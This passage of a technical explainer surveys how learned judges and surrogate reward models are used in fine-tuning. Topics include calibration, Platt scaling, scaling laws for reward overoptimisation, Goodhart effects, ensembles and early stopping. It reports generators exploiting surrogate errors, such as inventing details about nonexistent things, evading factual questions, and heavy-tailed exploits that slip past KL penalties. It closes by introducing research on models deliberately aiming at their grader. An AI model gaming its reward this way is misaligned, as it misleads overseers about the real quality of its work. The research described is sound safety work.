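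People rated the fine-tuned model higher than the original, and with about 300 prompts in the ten languages, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the Llama judge's average in those languages rose 2.4 times as much as people's. The judge's average was close to people's for the original model (3.36 and 3.31) but 0.55 higher for the fine-tuned one. Comparing the averages before fine-tuning would not have predicted this gap.

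Some of the gap could come from how people use the scale, for instance if they are reluctant to give a 5. That would not explain why people preferred the old model's response in 35% of comparisons while the judge preferred it in only 10%. Random variation between human raters could account for part of this difference, because it makes wins and losses more even, but it would not normally halve the average gain. Together, the two measures suggest that the judge overrated the new responses.

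People's ratings rose too, so the gap does not prove over-optimisation. People rated only one fine-tuned version, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred one from earlier in training. The judge that showed the larger gain was never used as the reward, so the gap does not show that the generator exploited a flaw peculiar to the reward judge. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that language models in general favour "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". Length may also contribute to the gap. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that side-by-side comparison makes both models and people more biased towards wordiness and tone.

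Whitehouse and colleagues also conclude that trained judges overestimate less than untrained ones. The evidence is indirect, because the table compares the Llama judge with people in ten languages and with the other models in all 47. Across all 47, the gain measured by the Llama judge was only slightly smaller than the gain measured by Qwen3-32B. The size of the overestimate is unknown for the 37 languages that people did not rate, including Bengali.

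The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the native speakers' ratings, because it didn't include a generator trained against an untrained judge. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used an untrained judge to fine-tune a Norwegian model. The judge wrote poor Norwegian itself and graded overall quality with the help of an English reference answer. Native speakers still found the resulting model more fluent than one trained on machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training on Norwegian text and to fine-tuning only on its own responses. MENLO's generator also trained only on its own responses, and its judge was just three percentage points more accurate on outcomes than the untrained version. Repeating the fine-tuning with the untrained judge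 and having the same people rate the result would show what the 81,014 human annotations added.

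## Rewarding good decisions with a learned judge

MENLO's judges scored responses from 1 to 5, and only native speakers could show that the scores had become too generous. A judge that gives probabilities is easier to check. If it rates a hundred answers as 80% likely to be correct, about eighty of them should be correct. Two projects have used such probabilities as the reward for fine-tuning.

### The surrogate reader

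In the earlier project, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model of the time, to write paragraphs that state how confident it is in its claims. They rewarded the model for paragraphs that helped readers make better forecasts. Their motivating example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a language model. If the note confidently names the wrong condition, she treats the wrong condition, but if it gives 60% to one condition and mentions two others, she can plan for all three.

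The training data came from trivia questions with known answers. For each question x, the generator wrote a paragraph z on the topic. A reader then used only the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability, written f(x, z). The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer y:

R = log f(x, z)_y

One paragraph was about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. It gave *Treasure Island* a probability of 75% and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. *Treasure Island* is correct, so the reward was ln 0.75, or −0.29. If *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* had been correct, the reward would have been ln 0.15, or −1.90.

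With this reward, the generator earns the most on average by stating its probabilities honestly. Suppose its first guess is right 75% of the time and there is one alternative. Stating 75% earns −0.56 on average, stating 50% earns −0.69 and stating 99% earns −1.16. An overconfident guess can still earn a high reward by luck on a single question, which is the usual weakness of scoring by outcomes, but the luck averages out over the 40,000 questions used for reinforcement learning.

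Having people or a large commercial model read every paragraph would have been too slow. Band and colleagues therefore had Claude 2.0 make forecasts from paragraphs on 20,000 questions and trained two smaller models to imitate it, which together form the surrogate reader. One lists the answers a paragraph suggests, and the other, trained with cross-entropy, gives each answer a probability. Claude served as the expert, and the surrogate's training data included no human forecasts.

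The second model rates each answer separately, so its probabilities need not sum to one. The generator could exploit this by writing paragraphs that get every candidate a 90%. A normalising term prevents it:

R = log f̃(x, z)_y − λ · |1 − Σ f̃(x, z)_y′|

Here f̃ is the surrogate's forecast and the sum runs over all the answers. If two candidates each get 90%, the probabilities sum to 1.8, and the penalty is 4 with λ = 5, the value used in training. Band and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are again optimal whenever λ is above 1. Scaling all the probabilities up by 1% raises the logarithm by about 0.01, so a much weaker penalty would make it worthwhile to inflate them.

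A KL penalty with β = 0.1 kept the generator close to its starting point, a model that had already learned to express confidence by imitating summaries written by Claude. Each summary covered eight paragraphs on the same topic and stated more confidence in claims that appeared in more of them.

The next table shows how well Claude and human readers could forecast from the paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability forecasters gave their top answer and the share of those answers that were correct, after grouping forecasts by that probability.

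| Reader | Generator | Top answer correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | Rewarded for correctness only | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Claude 2.0 | Before reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Claude 2.0 | Rewarded by the surrogate reader | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| People | Rewarded for correctness only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| People | Before reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| People | Rewarded by the surrogate reader | 60.1% | 0.116 |

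The gains also appeared with human readers, but the comparison with the first generator overstates them. That generator presents every claim as fact, so its calibration error equals its error rate. A fairer comparison is with the generator before reinforcement learning, which reduced calibration error among human readers from 0.163 to 0.116.

The human readers were also unusually similar to Claude. They were crowdworkers who had passed tests built on clear-cut examples and were told to take the text literally. Band and colleagues dropped five of the fifteen when their agreement with Claude fell. A practising doctor would bring her own knowledge to a note and might read "fairly sure" differently. On biomedical questions written by experts, with Claude as the reader, the calibration error was 0.342, only a little better than the 0.389 before reinforcement learning.

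The surrogate reader's task was fairly easy because it only had to identify what a paragraph claimed. The reward took the correct answer from the dataset. Most expert tasks come with no such answer, so the judge has to estimate whether an output is right.

### What recalibration changes

Suppose a judge gives each of ten decisions a 90% chance of being good, and an expert finds that only six are. If 90% were accurate, six or fewer would be good only about 1% of the time, so the judge is probably overconfident. One correction is to divide its odds by 6, since a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, while six good decisions in ten mean odds of 1.5 to 1.

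Platt scaling is a slightly more general correction:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. Dividing the odds by 6 corresponds to a = 1 and b = −1.79. Here is what this does to four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Before | After | Relative to group average, before | Relative to group average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
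| A | 95% | 76% | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| B | 90% | 60% | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| C | 80% | 40% | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| D | 50% | 14% | −0.29 | −0.33 |

Best-of-n selection returns A in both cases, because the scores keep their order whenever a is positive. A developer who only picks the top-scoring answer gains nothing from this kind of recalibration.

Recalibration matters when the size of the score matters. If the developer accepts every answer scored above 70%, A, B and C pass under the original scores, but only A passes under the corrected ones. Recalibration also affects reinforcement learning. In the last two columns, C falls from slightly above average to below it, so training would now make C less probable.

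This kind of correction cannot separate the six good decisions from the four bad ones, because all ten have the same score. A judge that gave all ten 60% would be perfectly calibrated on this sample but useless as a reward. Developers therefore also need to measure how often a good output scores higher than a bad one.

Ten labels are also too few to set the correction precisely, since six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Platt scaling needs relatively few labels because it fits only two numbers, using the labels at every score.

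### A language model converted into a judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used Platt scaling in a reward for mathematics. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they used, FxAI-DM. The judge is an adapted version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with a trained final layer that gives a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. FuturixAI had trained it on decisions in general, without data on how people rate answers. To score a solution, the judge reads it and the problem, but not the reference answer, and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect".

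Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the judge answers once with each order and the score is the average. If "correct" gets 90% when listed first and 80% when listed second, the score is 85%. This averaging, unlike Platt scaling, can change which answer ranks highest.

Platt scaling comes second. About 100 labels were enough to fit it in tests on fixed datasets, but for the fine-tuning runs Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models. The labels came from an answer key, so no expert was involved. The fitted values were a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which lower a probability of 90% to 85%.

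The generator, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems at each of 100 training steps. Training used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average score but does not divide by the standard deviation, which suits a judge that gives probabilities. In 57% of the groups, the eight solutions were either all right or all wrong, so their scores differed little and the differences were mostly noise. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would have made that noise as large as the real differences in other groups.

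### A floor and a ceiling

The runs differed only in their reward. The test was a set of 500 competition problems, graded with reference answers:

| Reward during fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary Qwen3.8-27B as the judge | 75.5% |
| FxAI-DM, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward, a coin toss for each solution, is a control. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, perhaps because training brings out habits they already have. Without this control, it would be unclear whether the judge contributed anything to the 4.65-point gain in its run. The random run gained 0.65 points, which could be chance, and the judge's run beat it by 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 6.

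Training with the answer key shows how much the generator can learn from these problems, in this many steps, when every solution is graded correctly. Training with the judge raised the score by 4.65 points, and the two runs ended only 0.1 points apart. The interval for that difference runs from 1.75 points worse than the answer key to 1.5 points better, so the judge may still have lost over a third of the available gain.

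The answer key also helps to interpret side effects. The average solution grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens with FxAI-DM as the reward, and to 1,049 with the answer key as the reward. Because the answer key doesn't favor long answers, the extra length was probably useful reasoning rather than a way to exploit any bias the judge might have toward length.

The ordinary Qwen judge used the same base model, prompt, averaging and calibration procedure as FxAI-DM, but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. This control separates the effect of FuturixAI's training from that of the underlying model's size and knowledge. FxAI-DM scored 1.3 points higher, but the interval includes zero, so much of the gain may come from having any 27-billion-parameter model judge a 1.7-billion-parameter one. An expert's surrogate often lacks that advantage because the generator it judges has as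 much knowledge as it does.

No run used FxAI-DM without Platt scaling, so the experiment does not show that calibration itself made the generator better. Each kind of training also had only one run, and even testing the same saved model twice gave different scores, 73.9% and 74.9%.

### Whether calibration lasted

Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether each of the 25,600 solutions in every run was correct, but used this information in the reward only when the answer key was the reward. This let them check the judge as the generator's output changed. Throughout training, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, and there was no sign of over-optimisation in 100 steps. FxAI-DM's calibration error over the run was 0.074, about half the ordinary Qwen judge's 0.141.

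The judge was no longer well calibrated when the problems became harder. In a second experiment, the generator trained only on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the generator's solutions an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

A change in the mix of right and wrong solutions could explain much of this. The share of correct solutions fell from 36% in the data used to fit the correction to 17%. That change alone would give a solution scored at 50% about a 27% chance of being correct. The same explanation fits the small error in the opposite direction on the full training set, where the generator had solved most problems at least half the time. The hard problems were also harder to judge. The chance that a correct solution outscored a wrong one fell from 96% to 89%.

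Fine-tuning is meant to change the mix of good and bad outputs, so a correction fitted once may become inaccurate even when the judge still ranks outputs well. Refitting it requires new labels, and the case on clinical notes covers how to choose them.

The reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for wrong solutions. The judge estimated which step contained the first error, and the solution earned half the fraction of steps before it. If the judge placed the first error in step 7 of 10, the solution earned half of 6/10, or 0.3. This matters on hard problems because when all eight attempts fail, an answer key gives them all zero, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

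To test whether the steps flagged by the judge were real errors, the researchers took 800 failed solutions and had the original generator continue from just before the flagged step and from just after it. The flagged steps evidently did harm, since the generator reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time from before them and 6.9% of the time from after them. With randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%.

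Fine-tuning on the hard problems with the judge alone raised accuracy on the 500 test problems to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. Combining the answer key with partial credit gave 75.7%, but the extra 0.4 points could be due to chance.

The judge was less reliable outside mathematics. Before any correction to its probabilities, computer code that it rated more than 90% likely to be correct passed its tests only 74% of the time. A judge that reads code without running it can miss rare cases that make the code fail. Fitting the correction to 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but it could not add information about which programs would fail.

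### A facilitation judge that taught bad rules

There is no set of correct answers for whether a facilitator should interrupt a discussion. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built an AI facilitator for text chats in which three people discussed a policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity. After each message, the facilitator had to decide whether to speak and what to write.

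The facilitator's weights never changed. Instead, the facilitator followed a playbook of written rules, which the same language model, in a separate role, revised over 30 rounds. An LLM judge compared the facilitator's choices under the new playbook with its choices under the previous one, and the judge's verdicts determined which rules were kept. The verdicts therefore served as a proxy reward, although the judge followed a written rubric and was not fitted to ratings.

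To check the rubric, the researchers collected votes from 20 annotators on 50 decision points, with four votes on each. With the first rubric, the judge's agreement with the majority was only 0.29, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). When the researchers still used this rubric for learning, the playbook acquired a rule that no annotator had endorsed, which required the facilitator to step in each time a set number of messages had passed. The researchers could see the bad rule because the playbook was in plain English. A generator fine-tuned on the same verdicts might have learned the same habit without a written rule they could inspect.

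The disagreements showed that annotators first considered how the conversation was going. The new rubric therefore has the judge classify the conversation, for example as productive, stalled or settled, before it scores the timing. The rubric also caps scores for serious faults, so a message that misdescribes the discussion gets at most 2 out of 5 for content. With these changes, kappa rose to 0.70. The judge matched the majority on 80% of the points, including every point where at least three of the four annotators agreed.

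The researchers had used these same 50 points to improve the rubric. The 0.70 therefore shows that the new rubric fits those votes, but not how well the judge would agree with people about other conversations. A rubric is less able to memorise examples than a neural network, and considering the state of a conversation first is sensible in general, so agreement on new points may well be higher than 0.29, but its size is unknown. Testing the judge on another 50 points would have required only ten more judgements from each annotator.

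A live trial provides some indirect evidence. On 736 held-out decisions, the learned facilitator won 61.4% of the judge's comparisons with facilitators that used hand-written prompts, counting ties as half a win. Liu and colleagues then ran 462 new conversations with the learned facilitator and compared them with 432 earlier ones. Participants in the new conversations reported less friction (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale) but rated the facilitator 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive.

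The second group had started with lower expectations of AI facilitators, and after adjustment for this, the drop was 0.09 points, which could be due to chance. Still, the learned facilitator spoke 25% less often than the hand-written ones, and the judge may have rated silence too highly. It scored decisions one at a time, so its scores could not reflect how a long series of silences would feel to the group.

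### Judging steps with hindsight

The facilitation judge received only the messages before each decision. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when its input also includes what happened next. The judge was JEV, a commercial model that returns scores and choices instead of text, and the main test was a household game in which an agent types commands.

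In one game, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the agent first put the mug away cold. Given only the game up to each action, JEV scored this mistake at 0.79 and the later step of opening the microwave at 0.20. With the whole game as input, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76.

The researchers added JEV's scores to the outcome reward while fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They varied both what JEV saw and what they asked it. The trained model then completed these shares of the tasks:

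| What JEV saw | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did this action help?" |
|---|---|---|
| The game up to the action | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The whole game | 69.3% | 82.9% |

Hindsight helped only with the second question. Once the whole game is visible, the answer to whether the task succeeds is the same for every action, so the scores do little to distinguish the actions that mattered. Training on outcomes alone gave 72.8%, but that figure comes from another paper, so the comparison among the four new runs is more reliable. JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it played the game itself, which suggests that a useful judge doesn't have to be good at the task.

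Heating a mug in this game reliably works, so what happens after a step is good evidence of whether it was useful. The results of medical decisions depend more on chance, and hindsight could bias a judge as it biased the members of the public who rated the two physicians' decisions to operate. For such decisions, developers can hide the result from the judge and check the probabilities it gives against the outcomes of many similar cases.

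## Experiments on how far a surrogate can be optimised

Agnihotri and Kapoor could track their judge's errors through 100 training steps because they had an answer key for every problem. Developers who rely on expert ratings rarely see when fine-tuning starts to do harm. To find that point, researchers replace the expert with a model that can score every output at every stage, and treat its score as the true reward.

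### A gold model in place of the expert

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the design of these experiments. Its stand-in for human raters, the "gold" model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier OpenAI work on human preferences. Given two answers, it always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained surrogates of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each surrogate, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

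The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the surrogate's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger surrogates had a smaller β. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

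For best-of-n selection, the researchers calculated the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that this formula is an upper bound, so the true divergence can be lower. For example, if a generator always writes the same answer, choosing the best of sixteen changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

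The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so a developer who stops well before the peak loses fairly little of the gain. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Half that distance takes only 12 answers per prompt and gives a gain of 0.94, or 75% of the maximum.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because reinforcement learning moved the generator much further for the same gain. When the researchers compared the methods at equal surrogate scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

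With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped considerably. The method may still work for a developer with 300 expert ratings, since the conceptual reasoning judge improved after training on 343 critiques. That judge started from a much stronger language model, which could already do part of the task. The 2,000-comparison threshold probably reflects the limits of the GPT-3 models of the time more than the number of labels a surrogate needs today.

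The design also leaves out errors in the expert's ratings. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas an expert may favour an output that only looks good. Over-optimisation against a surrogate trained on a real expert's ratings could therefore be worse than these curves show.

### How the gain depends on the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but did not find a simple formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

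They derive this from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The labels show which response is better in M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. However the generator uses those labels, its average gain is at most

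σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Half of the proof concerns K. Before optimisation, the generator's choice of response is independent of the reward. An inequality from information theory then limits the average gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other limit depends on M. The M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses will suit a given prompt. Even with perfect information about their rewards, the generator could only pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies.

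In the next table, p is 0.01, chosen for illustration, and K is high enough that only the labels matter. The last two columns show the KL divergence at which the two limits are equal and the number of answers per prompt that best-of-n selection needs to reach it.

| Comparisons | Cap on the gain | KL divergence where the limits meet | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.97σ | 1.95 | 18 |
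| 1,000 | 2.47σ | 3.04 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | 5.30 | about 545 |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ | 7.60 | about 5,400 |

Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the cap by about a third, and the next tenfold increase raises it by a fifth. In this model, a developer with 1,000 comparisons has little reason to select from more than about 56 answers, because a larger gain isn't possible with that many labels.

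Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come close to the cap. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking. The guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which takes 80,000 comparisons when p is 0.01. Most expert projects collect fewer than that, so the theory limits their possible gain but doesn't guarantee one.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The researchers trained surrogates with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score each surrogate reached. For the smallest surrogates, the predicted curve, in √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a curve proportional to M explained 57.1%.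 A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish it from the predicted curve. For the two larger sizes, further tests favoured the predicted curve. It also fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Each prompt in the training data came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The measured benefit of more labels therefore comes partly from more varied prompts. A developer with 600 comparisons could spread them over 300 prompts and might do better than the curve suggests. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best number of answers, so a developer without that score would fall slightly short of the reported peaks. They tested best-of-n selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, but did not fine-tune a generator.

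The law applies to pairwise comparisons rather than ratings, and it assumes idealised rewards. Real gold scores for four test prompts had fewer very high values than a normal distribution would. The model also assumes that a label gives no information about responses outside its pair, whereas a surrogate is useful because it generalises to unlabelled outputs. The caps in the table therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts. The slow growth with more labels is better supported, since it appeared in every experiment.

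### Why selection favours the surrogate's errors

A surrogate can be right on average and still overrate the answers it ranks highest. Suppose its score is the true reward, with a variance of 1, plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. The error averages zero across all answers, but the answer with the highest score probably has both a high true reward and a positive error. With sixteen answers, the highest score is on average 2.16 above the mean, of which 1.44 is true reward and 0.72 is error.

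Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When rewards and errors are normally distributed, the share of the surrogate's score due to error stays the same however many answers there are. Here that share is a third, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the surrogate's score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall after the peak to outputs unlike any the surrogate learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the surrogate may give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. Further optimisation produces more of these answers, so the errors grow.

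### Surrogates with the same accuracy

Developers usually choose a surrogate by its accuracy on held-out labels. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then used each in turn as the expert and the other nine as surrogates. The rank correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and the quality of the optimised generator was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Surrogates with similar accuracy sometimes produced generators of quite different quality.

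The correlation was even weaker in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which used 13 existing reward models as surrogates and a different one, ArmoRM, as the true reward. It stayed below 0.4 for all four generators and was sometimes negative, even after the researchers adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that were probably harmless.

An accuracy score counts every wrong ranking equally, but an error's effect on training depends on which outputs it involves. If the average answer scores 3 and a terrible one gets 1.5 instead of 1, reinforcement learning still makes the terrible answer less likely. Errors on outputs that the generator almost never writes have little effect. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre answer was much more likely than the best at the start, so training on the true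 rewards concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, training moved straight to the best one.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give the clearest example of what accuracy can miss. They trained two surrogates, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, on labels from a gold model that averaged two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. Each surrogate predicted 79.8% of held-out labels correctly. They fine-tuned two small generators against each surrogate, then asked the generators ordinary factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels.

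| Generator | Surrogate used as the reward | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before fine-tuning) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before fine-tuning) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen surrogate gave higher scores to answers that stated details confidently, and the Llama surrogate to answers that looked diligent, such as those explaining how to find the information. Neither could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Llama generator answered 35% of the factual questions correctly before fine-tuning and 2% after training against the Llama surrogate. Held-out accuracy did not reveal either fault, but a few dozen questions about nonexistent things would have revealed both.

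*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar divergence between generators trained with two judges that had comparable benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one generator kept improving while the other got much worse. Accuracy is more useful when a developer only wants to select among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted the results of best-of-n selection, but the results of reinforcement learning also depended on whether the generator and the surrogate came from the same model family.

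A developer can learn more from the same number of test ratings by changing which outputs are rated. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted the outcome better when each prompt had more answers, even with the same labelling budget. Sixty ratings give 30 comparisons between answers to the same prompt if they cover two answers to each of 30 prompts, but 120 if they cover five answers to each of 12 prompts. For reinforcement learning, the most informative comparisons were between very good and middling answers, because the generator soon stops writing bad ones.

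### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not make the surrogate's errors less harmful. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

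In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, with a light penalty (β = 0.005), the gold score levelled off instead of falling, while the surrogate's score kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the surrogate's gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. For example, if the surrogate's score rises by two standard deviations and the gold score by one, the unmatched share is 50%. So a developer can use a penalty that prevents serious damage and still greatly overestimate the improvement.

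Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can also fail completely when the surrogate's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t², so that one output in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. If the generator writes such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 20 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, so a penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts less than 0.01. The true reward hardly changes, because 99% of the outputs are the same as before.

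The exploit needs less divergence when the errors are even larger. If the generator produces errors above 100,000, it needs them in only one of every 10,000 outputs to gain the same 20 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.001. No fixed penalty on divergence prevents this exploit.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward can rise without bound as the penalty is relaxed. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. An automated search found text that one of the models overrated, but the text was so improbable that using it would have increased the KL divergence far more than the score.

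Keeping the scores of a surrogate fitted to expert ratings within the experts' scale limits the size of its errors. If the surrogate reports an expected level between 1 and 5, it can't overrate an output by 1,000 points, but it can still make the ordinary error of giving a 4.8 to an output that deserves a 2. The section on clinical notes covers how to find such overrated outputs. The errors also probably depend on quality, since a surrogate has usually been trained on few excellent outputs and may score those least accurately.

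### Using several surrogates

If different surrogates make different mistakes, a developer can use their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five surrogates on the same 46,000 comparisons, varying only the random seed. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

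Suppose the five surrogates score one output 4.5, 4.4, 4.6, 4.5 and 2.0, and all score a second output 3.8. The first output has the higher average, 4.0. But its lowest score is 2.0, and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to 3.5, so both cautious methods choose the second output.

With noisy labels, best-of-n selection by the average eventually over-optimised, but neither cautious method did, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single surrogate needed 0.2, which removed much of the improvement.

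Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They trained 25 surrogates for each task, using five base models that differed only in their random seed during pretraining. The surrogates had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels but disagreed about the outputs of optimised generators, especially when the surrogates came from different base models. Ensembles that mixed base models worked better than ensembles built on one, but neither kind removed the errors that all the members shared. Generators trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, and generators trained for helpfulness overused a few answer formats.

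*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble cancels independent errors, but that the generator then converges on whatever bias the members share. Surrogates fitted to one expert's 300 ratings will all learn that expert's habits and have the same gaps in their training sample. Combining the Qwen and Llama surrogates from the experiment on invented facts might have balanced confident detail against evasion, but it would not have added any ability to recognise a false answer.

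### Stopping early

Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the surrogate's score doesn't show where the peak is. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a generator trained on medical prompts with rubric-based rewards reached its best gold score, 31.2%, at around step 240. By step 600, the gold score had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy reward had risen to 72%. On science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. A developer could not have told from the rising proxy reward which run had the much larger decline.

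Expert ratings of recent outputs can reveal the larger declines. If each output either passes or fails and about 30% pass, a developer who compares two batches of 60 ratings can distinguish a fall of roughly 16 percentage points from chance. That would reveal the decline in science but not the one in medicine. Because smaller declines can be missed, it makes sense to stop somewhat early. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, a developer who goes half the distance to the peak still gets three quarters of the gain.

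Developers can also put some true ratings directly into the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the surrogate's score with the gold score for a random sample of outputs and subtracted a penalty if the surrogate had overrated the output by too much. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones with the same expected total. Raising the share of checked outputs from 2% to 20% increased the generator's win rate, as judged by two language models that compared the answers, by about 4 percentage points. But a run produced about 307,000 outputs, so checking even 2% would take more than 6,000 ratings, or about 1,000 hours of an expert's time at ten minutes each. Most expert projects would do better to use the ratings to retrain the surrogate, as in the next case.

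### Generators that aim at the grader

In all these experiments, the generator found the surrogate's mistakes by trial and error. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once a model could deliberately manipulate its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a related tendency they call reward-seeking, which is the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

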